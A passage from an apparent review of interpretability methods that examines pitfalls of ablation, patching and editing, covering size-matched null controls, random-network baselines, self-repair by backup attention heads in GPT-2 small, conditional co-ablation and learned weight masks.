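Ablating inputs causes the same problem. Attribution methods rank the pixels of an image by how much they affect a classifier's answer. A common way to check a ranking is to replace the top pixels with a constant and see whether accuracy falls, but the altered images look unlike the images the classifier was trained on.

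In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68 to 0.5 percent, but new networks trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information a classifier needs, and much of the original network's drop in accuracy occurred because it had not been trained on such images.

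The ROAR (remove and retrain) test removes the pixels that a method ranks highest from both the training and the test images, then trains new networks. A good ranking should make accuracy fall quickly. Three widely used basic methods did no better than a random ranking.

One experiment used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which were informative. Without retraining, a ranking that put the uninformative inputs first looked good, because accuracy fell almost at once as inputs were removed. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75 percent of the inputs were gone and only the informative ones were left.

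But a retrained network may use information that the original ignored, so ROAR measures what a network could use. Retraining causes the same difficulty with lottery tickets. If several inputs carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry importance maps.

### Perturbations of the same size

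Researchers can instead keep the network fixed and compare each ablation with an equally large perturbation at the same place. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (Kousar and Zia, 2026) does this for a family of image classifiers with two kinds of block. Attention blocks compare image patches with one another. Mamba blocks read the patches in sequence and keep a running state, with settings that depend on the input.

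If a block's output is x and its average output is x̄, mean ablation adds the perturbation

δ = x̄ − x

to the residual stream. For the control, Kousar and Zia left x in place and added the entries of δ in a shuffled order, using the same shuffle for every image. For example, (3, 0, −4) might become (−4, 3, 0). Both vectors have length 5, but the second no longer points in a direction related to what the block computed. The content effect is the accuracy lost in the real ablation minus the accuracy lost in the control, averaged over ten shuffles.

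They tested three sizes of MambaVision (T, S and B, from smallest to largest) on 50,000 ImageNet images. To check that the method could detect content at all, they also tested two classifiers that use only attention, Swin-T and DeiT-Small. All figures in the table are percentage points of accuracy, except those in the last column.

| Model | Average damage per block | Average content effect | Largest positive effect | Largest negative effect | Content share |
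|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | −0.016 | +0.19 | −0.16 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | −0.010 | +0.25 | −0.33 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | +0.037 | +0.13 | −0.01 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | +0.071 | +1.01 | −1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | −0.108 | +4.22 | −8.75 | 0.91 |

For MambaVision-T, the 90 percent interval for the content effect averaged over blocks runs from −0.044 to +0.016 points. DeiT-Small's average is slightly negative, because positive and negative effects partly cancel. The largest effects in single blocks are much smaller in MambaVision than in DeiT-Small, where the real ablation did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control.

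Part of that difference arises because removing any one MambaVision block does little damage. The content share corrects for this by dividing the typical content effect by the typical damage, after allowing for noise. MambaVision's content share is similar to Swin-T's and far below DeiT-Small's, so the study doesn't show that MambaVision is unique in this respect.

The control changes the conclusion about one attention block in MambaVision-T. Removing the block caused a drop of 1.13 points, more than removing any other, so it would rank as the most important in an ordinary ablation study. But the shuffled perturbation caused a larger drop, 1.29 points. This block receives the largest perturbation relative to the residual stream, and its position is more sensitive than those of the Mamba blocks. Its high rank is therefore weak evidence that it computes something especially important.

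A content effect near zero doesn't prove that a block's content is irrelevant. The real ablation removes the block's variation between images, while the control keeps it and adds a scrambled copy, so the two could do similar damage for different reasons. In DeiT-Small's first layer, the control did 10.1 points of damage and the real ablation 1.4, so shuffling can do harm of its own. Kousar and Zia addressed this with a second control that flips the signs of random entries but keeps each entry in its place. It gave nearly the same average for MambaVision-T, which makes it less likely that shuffling alone explains the result. But this control is a weaker test than shuffling, because about half the entries keep their sign and are treated exactly as in the real ablation.

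### Removing whole groups

Removing all six Mamba blocks from MambaVision-T lowered performance by 3.9 points, 3.7 times the sum of the effects of removing each block alone. Removing all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, 7.0 times the corresponding sum. Across the three model sizes, the ratio ranged from 3.7 to 8.4.

A control for a group of blocks has to preserve the angles between the blocks' perturbations. Two perturbations of length 1 add up to length 2 if they point the same way. If each gets its own shuffle, they end up nearly perpendicular, and their sum has a length of only about 1.4. Kousar and Zia therefore also used one shuffle for all the blocks of a stage. This control lowered performance by 1.8 points for the Mamba group and 7.8 for the attention group, still far less than the real ablations did. The groups therefore seem to carry content that the network needs,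 even though tests of single blocks barely detect it, possibly because the remaining blocks compensate for a missing one.

The evidence is weaker for pairs of blocks. Of the four pairs that did the most extra damage when removed together, only one did significantly more than the aligned control.

Kousar and Zia also tested how much the Mamba blocks depend on their input-dependent settings. They replaced these settings with averages over images, keeping a separate average for each position. Doing this in all the Mamba blocks caused 20 to 32 percent as much damage as disabling those blocks, depending on the model. In a single block of MambaVision-T, even replacing the settings with one average for all positions caused a drop of at most 0.23 points.

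In MambaVision, Mamba blocks always precede attention blocks within a stage, so the experiments can't separate the effects of block type and depth. They cover one hybrid family, one trained copy of each size and one dataset. The result also depends on the measure and the images. Almost every block in MambaVision-T had a small but significant content effect on the probability of the correct class, but this effect mostly changed the model's confidence rather than its ranking of classes. On images with added Gaussian noise, removing the first Mamba block did 4.1 points more damage than the control.

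### Random networks

Some analyses produce convincing results even on a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions whose activity appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

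The equivalent check for a neural network is to run the whole analysis again on networks with random weights. If T is the strength of the finding in the trained network and T_b its strength in the b-th of B random networks, then

p = (1 + number of random networks with T_b ≥ T) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even this few can be enough for a test at the conventional 0.05 level.

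*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 random versions of the network. In every layer of BERT, a probe could predict whether a film review was positive better than chance, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did. The test measures what training added, so a layer that fails it may still contain the information, because the words themselves reveal a lot and random layers preserve much of it.

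Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a similar problem. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that, in many settings, SAEs get similar interpretability and reconstruction scores whether the underlying transformer is trained or random. A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the features.

Causal methods can fail this check too, according to studies that *The Dead Salmons* cites on circuit discovery and related techniques. This is less surprising because random networks contain subnetworks that can do a task without training, so a sufficiently flexible search will find something that fits. A random network usually can't do the task as a whole, so measuring how much accuracy it loses under ablation is not very informative. Researchers can instead test how well a proposed circuit reproduces the random network's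 own outputs.

Other controls are narrower. Randomising only the later layers while keeping the trained embeddings tests whether those layers contribute anything. Shuffling the labels tests whether the method can fit arbitrary answers.

Passing these tests still doesn't make an explanation unique. For example, a network might copy an input of 0 or 1 into two units and output the larger of their values. A circuit with either unit alone then matches the network on every input, and preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help, because both have one unit. But if we set the first unit to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only the second unit still outputs 0. The same test on the second unit rules out the circuit with only the first, leaving only the circuit with both.

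### Switching on an unused pathway

Interventions that insert information can also make a part look functional when the network doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied activation patching along a single direction. If h is the current activation, h′ is the activation on another input and v is a direction of length 1, the patched activation is

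h + (v·h′ − v·h) v.

A network that copies its input x to its output illustrates the problem. Its three hidden units hold x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could affect it but is always 0, so only the third transmits the input.

Suppose the current input is 1 and the other input is 5, so the hidden units are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Patching along the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch uses the difference in the first unit to change the second unit, which creates a pathway that no ordinary input activates.

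Makelov and colleagues then looked for this in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, where the model uses the order of the names to find the right one. They trained one direction in the hidden layer of an MLP that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and another in the residual stream. Each was trained so that patching it between prompts with opposite name orders would make the model prefer the wrong name. They then removed the part of each direction that the next weight matrix maps to zero. The table shows the reduction in the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 percent eliminates the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

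| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 124% |
| The trained direction | 47% | 141% |
| The direction without the ignored part | 14% | 128% |

Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on the component that does not affect later computation. Patching the whole MLP activation did not weaken the model's preference at all. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect when the corresponding component was removed, so patching along a direction can also find something the model uses.

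*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion" and regards such results as facts about how networks represent information. It points out that the third unit in the copying network also fails the test. If we remove the part that the output weights ignore, patching gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That objection depends on a detail of the calculation. The remaining direction is shorter than 1. If we rescale it to length 1, as the patching formula assumes, the output is 5 again. The misleading direction behaves in the same way, giving 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it. The test therefore can't separate the two directions in this small network, whichever version we use. It has more power in GPT-2, where the MLP has 3,072 hidden units and the next matrix can transmit up to 768 directions. (Makelov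 and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the small network, because rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles of the directions.)

Wu and colleagues also note that patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues favor measuring the shift in the model's preference, because several components can contribute to an answer even when none can change it alone. Both measures are reasonable, but neither shows whether the network normally uses the direction. The result from patching the whole MLP is better evidence on that question, though it could also mean that two signals the network uses cancel within the MLP. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require.

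### Where editing works

To check that they have found where a model stores something, researchers often edit that place and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this approach on 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. To locate a fact, they added noise to the subject of a prompt, restored the original MLP outputs in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned. Separately, they edited the weights of one MLP at a time to make the model give a new answer.

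The location of the fact hardly predicted where editing worked. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in success, and adding the localization results raised this to 94.8 percent. Editing succeeded almost everywhere, with average scores above 96 percent in every layer tested except the last, so localization had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts and using other editing methods. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variation on average, and localization never added more than about three percentage points.

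An edit may succeed outside the layer where a fact was localized because it overrides information that other layers contribute. Makelov and colleagues add that an edit can activate an unused pathway, whether or not the edited weights store the fact. Neither explanation implies that the localization was wrong, since localization measures where information passes in an ordinary run, not where an edit can change the answer.

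*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) found the same problem with edits meant to make a model more truthful. An existing method used probes to select 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and added a fixed vector to their outputs. This made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads had much less effect. The selected heads often lost their advantage over this random control when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone matched fine-tuning across all the attention layers. None of the five had high probing accuracy.

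The random heads had therefore done badly at first because the edits to them were poor. A comparison between locations is fair only if the intervention works about equally well at each one. Even then, success shows only that a location can control the behaviour, and many locations may be able to do so.

### A processor whose workings are known

Researchers seldom know what each part of a trained network does, so they have little to check ablation results against. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by applying neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers. Engineers designed the chip, so its workings are fully known. Jonas and Kording removed each of its 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether the processor could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and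 Pitfall.

Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect on any game, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Removing any one of the remaining 385 affected only one or two games. These 385 transistors perform simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that many programs use, so it would be wrong to call one that is needed only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor".

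The measurements were correct, and better statistics or a different replacement value would not have prevented the mistake. The three games use a small part of what the processor can do, so a transistor that matters in only one of them may matter in many other programs. Removing that transistor shows that Donkey Kong depends on it, but not what it computes. To find that out, an experimenter would have to set the inputs of a group of transistors and observe its outputs, or test many more programs. The same caution applies when a researcher names an attention head after the one task that failed when the head was ablated.

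### Controls for a sound claim

Kousar and Zia provide a checklist for ablating blocks. Combining it with the other failures gives the following steps for testing whether a component carries a function:

1. Choose the behaviour, inputs and measures in advance, and include other behaviours before naming the component after one.
2. Calculate replacement values from the kind of inputs under test. On 384-pixel images, MambaVision-T had an average content effect of +0.23 points with averages from those images, but −0.005 with averages from 224-pixel images.
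3. Use more than one replacement value, and compare the ablation with several perturbations of the same size at the same place. A single shuffle gave a content effect of 1.65 points for Swin-T's first block, while the average over ten was 0.32.
4. Run the same code on a case with a known answer. Kousar and Zia froze the input-dependent settings of a Mamba language model that could copy repeated random text. Its copying accuracy fell from 19 percent to zero, so their method could detect the use of these settings where a task required it.
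5. Remove components in groups as well as singly, with controls that keep the perturbations aligned.
6. If a search found the component, repeat the search on random networks and test the result on new inputs.
7. If the evidence comes from patching or editing, try equally well-optimised interventions elsewhere, and check that the component varies on ordinary inputs and that removing it changes the behaviour.

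## Backup components and self-repair

Testing components in groups matters most when one can take over from another. In language models, such self-repair often hides part of the damage from an ablation. Researchers have studied it most closely in GPT-2 small, on the task of choosing between two names.

### A circuit for choosing a name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how the model does this task, known as indirect object identification. In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. This margin averaged 3.56, and the correct name scored higher 99.3 percent of the time.

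They worked backwards from the output. At each step they replaced a head's output, along one route only, with its value on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and looked for heads whose replacement changed the margin. This gave a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs three main steps:

1. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice.
2. Other heads pass on where it occurred, which steers the last group's attention away from "John".
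3. Three "name mover" heads attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the score of whichever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model makes a confident mistake.

If the model relies on detecting repetition, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. With such a sentence, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra sentence that mentioned "John" again did not increase errors.

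Removing all three name movers reduced the margin by only 5 percent, though it should have destroyed the behaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated their search in the ablated model and found other heads now promoting the correct name. They labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these behaved much like name movers, two attended to both names equally and copied both, and two mostly copied "John".

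A circuit that left out the backups could therefore match the model's answers and still wrongly predict failure once the name movers were gone. To guard against this, Wang and colleagues required a circuit C to match the model M under further damage too. For every set K of the circuit's heads,

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small, where F is the average margin. Their circuit, backups included, kept 87 percent of the full margin and passed when K was a random set or a whole class of heads. But a search for the worst K found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the circuit's entire margin. So the eight backups do not exhaust the ways in which the model can cope.

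### How the damage disappears

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the ablation on their own prompts, setting the heads' outputs to zero. The margin started at 2.57.

| Heads removed | Drop in margin, one head at a time, summed | Drop in margin, all together |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the single-head effects predict, and 2.2 times as much as the two group effects, 0.28 and 0.30. Damage to the blocks in MambaVision compounds in the same way. Even so, about half of the margin remains after all eleven heads are removed.

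Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads writes directly towards the correct name and away from the wrong one.

| Heads | Direct contribution, intact model | After removing the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backups | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |

They credit the backups with keeping the margin up, but the contribution of the other 133 heads grew slightly more, by 1.17 compared with 1.11 for the backups. Those 133 include the negative name movers, which presumably have less to suppress once the name movers stop writing the correct name. About half of the repair may therefore come from heads that normally lower the correct name's score, or at least from heads that nobody has labelled as backups.

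### Earlier signs of redundancy

Researchers had observed part of this before. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) deleted single layers from trained image classifiers. Most deletions hardly changed the error of a residual network, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum. In an older design without the running sum, deleting a layer reduced accuracy to chance.

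Attention heads were similarly dispensable. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), Michel, Levy and Neubig found that they could remove most heads of a translation model individually without a significant loss of quality. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), Voita and colleagues pruned 38 of the 48 encoder heads in another translation model with very little loss of quality. The second result is weaker evidence about the original model, because training continued during the pruning and the remaining heads could learn to replace the others.

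None of this showed that anything responded to the damage, because removing a head with a backup looks the same as removing a head that does nothing. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, DeepMind's language model, and found that a later layer compensated. They also found late MLPs that push down the model's leading prediction. Wang and colleagues had guessed that GPT-2's backups came from training with dropout, but McGrath and colleagues saw compensation in models trained without it.

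Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, report a related kind of robustness, to damaged input rather than ablation. They trained small transformers only on intact number sequences, and the models could still correctly continue many sequences in which some numbers had been corrupted. They also ablated all eight heads in one layer at a time. Accuracy averaged across layers stayed close to normal, though the average could hide one layer that matters a great deal.

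Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads in several model families and described two mechanisms. The first is the normalization step just before the output, which divides the residual stream by its size. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a margin of 4, and removing it also shortens the residual-stream vector from 10 to 9. The remaining 3 grows by a factor of 10/9, to 3.33, so the margin falls by 0.67 instead of 1, even though no other component has taken over the head's role.

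In the second mechanism, anti-erasure, neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If a head adds 1 and a neuron then subtracts 0.4, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the net loss is 0.6. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Normalization doesn't account for the backups in GPT-2 small. Gong and colleagues held the scale of every normalization step at its value in the intact model, and the known backups kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance.

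### Conditional co-ablation

To find backups systematically, Gong and colleagues begin with a set S of main components and ask which other components become more important when S is gone. For each candidate u they need four sets of logits: z₀ from the intact model, z_u without u, z_S without the main set, and z_Su without both. The score is

D(z_S − z_Su) − D(z₀ − z_u).

The function D measures the size of a change v in the logits,

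D(v) = E[Σ p_i (v_i − v̄)²],

where p_i is the intact model's probability for token i, v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, and E is an average over prompts. A shift of every logit by the same amount counts for nothing, since it leaves the predictions alone. For small changes, half of D is approximately the KL divergence. A component that matters equally before and after the removal of S scores zero, however important it is.

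They prove that scores of a more familiar kind can't do this job. Suppose the logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)b] w,

where q is 1 if the main set is present and 0 if it is not, b is the activity of a backup, which is 1, and w is the change in logits that favours the right answer. A second component, n, is also active but feeds into nothing. While q is 1, removing b has no effect, and neither does changing it slightly. The same is true of n. Any score calculated from a component's own activation, its gradient and the effect of removing it alone must therefore rate b and n equally. Once q is 0, removing b loses the answer, and removing n still changes nothing. (For values of 0 and 1, the bracket is simply the maximum of q and b.)

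They scored the 141 heads in GPT-2 small that are not name movers. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing the head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing the head after the name movers | 0.758 |
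| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with the wrong three heads as S | 0.40 |
| How closely the head's activity follows the name movers' in the intact model | 0.93 |

For the wrong sets, which serve as controls, Gong and colleagues generated 5,000 random trios of heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. Removing these trios did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much the removal impairs the model.

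The proof rules out only scores that consider each component in isolation. In the last row, comparing a head's activity with the name movers' does almost as well as conditional co-ablation, without removing anything. Measurements on the intact model can therefore reveal these backups, provided they relate components to one another.

The AUC of 0.941 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Only four of the eight known backups appear among the method's top eight heads. The test is also partly circular, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and seeing which heads responded. Gong and colleagues addressed this circularity with a second list of five likely backups, chosen by what heads attend to and copy in the intact model. On that list, their method reached an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

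Preventing the backups from responding gives more direct evidence. After removing the name movers, they held the eight known backups at the outputs they had produced in the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.57, so the backups' response accounts for some of the repair. Freezing the method's own top eight heads lowered the margin by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. But freezing eight heads chosen by similarity of activity lowered it by 1.97, so a large drop does not by itself identify a backup.

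The case for the method is weaker beyond this circuit. Across 12 tests on four kinds of head, its scores had an average rank correlation of only 0.12 with each head's contribution to the repair. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues removed the heads most responsible for continuing repeated sequences, plus ten more. On average, the damage was 6.7 times as large when those ten were chosen by their method as when they were chosen at random, and 6.9 times as large when they were chosen by a gradient-based score on the intact model.

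### The dose account

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that compensating components respond to the main component all the time, and that an ablation only makes this response visible. On this account, they are not dormant backups that switch on when the main component fails.

They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict, measured by the difference between the logits for "True" and "False". Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers varied them. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current prompt and a′ on its partner, they set it to

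a(λ) = (a + a′)/2 + λ(a − a′)/2.

The number λ sets how much the neuron's value is changed. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at λ = 0 it has the same value for both statements, and at λ = −1 it has the value that belongs to the opposite statement.

An ordinary ablation is also a dose, but the experimenter hasn't chosen its size. If a is 6 and a′ is 2, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2, well past the value for the opposite statement. Setting it to a dataset average of 4.5 is a dose of 0.25. For a pair with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same two replacements are doses of −20 and 2.5. An "ablation effect" averaged over many prompts can therefore mix quite different interventions.

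For each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later component, such as a neuron. They gave the component the value it would have on the partner prompt under the corresponding dose and recorded how far the verdict margin fell. A negative E means that the component works against the verdict. They report that

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is a fixed slope. They call a component with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

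On true statements, one counterweight in Gemma-2-9B contributes −1.06 logits to the margin in the intact model and −0.33, its own contribution, when the core's information is removed. The difference of −0.73 is its slope. Ablating the core would therefore look like it triggered 0.73 logits of repair, though the neuron had only stopped opposing a signal that was no longer there.

The researchers chose candidates from the weights alone, looking for components that promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Of the 81 candidates that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Slopes also tended to be steeper where the weights connected the component more directly to the core, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

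Ahmad and colleagues fitted the straight line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the responses at ½ and −½, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. Interpolating between neighbouring measurements predicted these responses better, as did a parabola. They acknowledge that the test establishes a smooth response, not specifically a linear one. They claim linearity only for doses between −1 and 1, because the responses level off beyond −1. Most of the evidence also comes from a single task, with the answer read at a single token.

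They tested the account on the name circuit by varying two of the three name movers. Seven of ten heads in later layers followed the line, all with negative slopes. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. This fits the figures from Gong and colleagues, in which unlabelled and opposing heads supplied half of the repair.

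### What would separate the two accounts

The accounts conflict less than their wording suggests. A negative slope means that a component contributes more as the main signal weakens, as one would expect of a backup. The dormant backup in the proof also follows the straight-line law. If q can take values between 0 and 1, the effect of removing b is (1 − q)w, which is zero at q = 1 and rises linearly as q falls, so a component can be dormant in the intact model without needing a switch to activate it.

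Gong and colleagues' own data show a gradual response. They scaled down the name movers in steps and measured how much margin the model lost, on average, when they also removed one of the eight backups.

| Share of the name movers' output removed | Effect of removing a backup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, with no sign of a threshold. The backups are also not quite dormant to begin with.

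Part of the disagreement arises because the two methods detect different things. Conditional co-ablation detects effects that grow in size, whatever their sign. A counterweight whose contribution goes from −1 to −0.3 ranks low because its effect shrinks, even though this change helps restore the margin. Conversely, "releasing opposition" is a poor description of the eight backups as a group, because their direct contribution was already positive before the ablation and increased after it.

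The results for head 6 in layer 10 are harder to reconcile. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical dormant backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when they remove the name movers. Ahmad and colleagues found no reliable slope for it. The difference in interventions is a likelier reason than the one name mover that Ahmad and colleagues left alone, which is in the same layer as head 6 and so cannot affect what it writes. Zeroing a name mover removes everything it writes, while a dose changes only the part that distinguishes one name from the other. The two groups also measured the head's contribution differently.

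A decisive experiment would vary all three name movers in small steps and record each backup on each prompt separately. If every backup switched on abruptly, but at a different point on each prompt, the average across prompts would still rise smoothly. The experiment should also strengthen the name movers beyond their normal output, which neither group did. If backups respond to the name movers' output at all times, a backup's contribution should keep falling as the name movers get stronger, and an idle backup should start to oppose the answer. If backups respond only to a loss of that output, their contributions would not change. Running the experiment with both scaled outputs and swapped names would show whether the choice of intervention explains the conflicting results for head 6.

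Whichever account is right, the drop of 0.28 is a poor measure of what the name movers do in the intact model.

### Sharing credit among redundant parts

One can describe the missing damage as an interaction. For two parts a and b, the interaction is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. If a and b both equal 1, the interaction is 1 when the output is their maximum, −1 when it is their product and 0 when it is their sum. For a larger set, the interaction is the effect of removing the whole set minus the individual effects and the interactions of all smaller sets inside it. Gong and colleagues prove that removing S changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all interactions that involve the candidate and at least one member of S. When S contains three name movers, there are seven such interactions, and conditional co-ablation measures their sum without measuring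 each one separately.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, turn these interactions into a score for each part. A part's Shapley value is the extra damage its removal does when the parts are removed one at a time, averaged over all possible orders. For y = max(a, b), whichever input is removed first does no damage and the other does 1, so each input gets ½. The scores always add up to the effect of removing everything, and a redundant part no longer scores zero. Dividing each interaction equally among the parts involved gives the same scores.

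The product also gives each input ½, because the first removal causes the entire loss and the second causes none. Shapley values therefore don't distinguish two parts that are each dispensable from two that are each essential. Distinguishing them requires examining the interaction itself, which has opposite signs in the two cases.

A component's credit can also differ from how much the intact model uses it. If the name movers are treated as one part and the backups as another, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. Each part gets half of this in addition to its own effect, which gives the name movers 0.28 + 0.36 = 0.64 and the backups 0.30 + 0.36 = 0.66. The backups therefore get slightly more credit, although in the intact model the name movers write more than four times as much towards the answer. Credit is also split among components that can do the same job. If any one of ten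 components can do an essential job worth 1, each gets 0.1 and ranks below a component that alone does a minor job worth 0.2.

The other obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation would require testing every subset of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, which is far too many. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but each order takes 144 ablations, so a thousand orders take 144,000, each averaged over many prompts. Conditional co-ablation needed 283 ablations for the name circuit. Also, when a head is ablated in a random order, on average half of the other heads have already been removed. Much of its score therefore comes from its effect on a model too damaged to do the task, which may have little to do with how the intact model works.

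### Facts spread over many neurons

Single ablations also tend to show little in factual recall. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from Anthropic's fellows programme, Shone and Dunlap (November 2026) reported that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. Most of the neurons involved represent concepts related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap concluded that facts are distributed but still readable, because several interpretable paths lead to the answer.

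Their work also qualifies the common claim that single neurons have mixed meanings. They looked at what neurons add to the model's output rather than at what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. The same neuron can still contribute to unrelated facts on different occasions. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so removing it could weaken both answers.

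Many neurons may need to be changed even if they don't back one another up. Each may add a little to the correct answer's lead, as with the pairs of units in the digit classifier, so that each removal reduces the lead by the same small amount. If the neurons were backups, the lead would hardly change at first and would then fall faster than expected from removing each one alone, as it does for the eleven heads in GPT-2 small.

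## Decomposing a network by what can be removed

Most of the ablations so far started with a component chosen in advance, such as a head, a neuron or a block. A network's functions may not match these components, so some researchers use an optimiser to find the parts instead. The optimiser removes as much as it can without changing the output, and whatever remains is the proposed mechanism.

### Learned weight masks

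Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, searched among single weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, chose one function it could perform and trained a mask for that function. The mask has one adjustable number l_i for each weight, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

σ(l_i) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l_i)).

At each step they drew a 0 or a 1 for every weight, multiplied the weights by these values, measured the loss on the chosen function and adjusted the l_i. Each weight started with a 90 percent chance of being kept, and a penalty on the l_i lowered this chance unless the function depended on the weight. The masks were all-or-nothing because adjustable multipliers could have rescaled the weights and created a function the network never had.

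Even a mask that only keeps or removes weights can create a function the network didn't already have, as happened with the lottery tickets in untrained networks. Csordás and colleagues therefore also inverted each mask, removing the weights it had kept and keeping the rest.

In one experiment, a network received two pairs of numbers and had to add each pair, modulo 100. The pairs had separate input and output units, but a network could have used the same hidden weights for both sums. The table shows accuracy with a mask trained on the first sum. Guessing would give 1 percent. The LSTM, a recurrent network, processes its input over several steps.

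| Network | Weights kept | First sum | Second sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Mask for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| Feedforward | All other weights | 20% | 94% |
| LSTM | Mask for the first sum | 100% | 1% |
| LSTM | All other weights | 2% | 100% |

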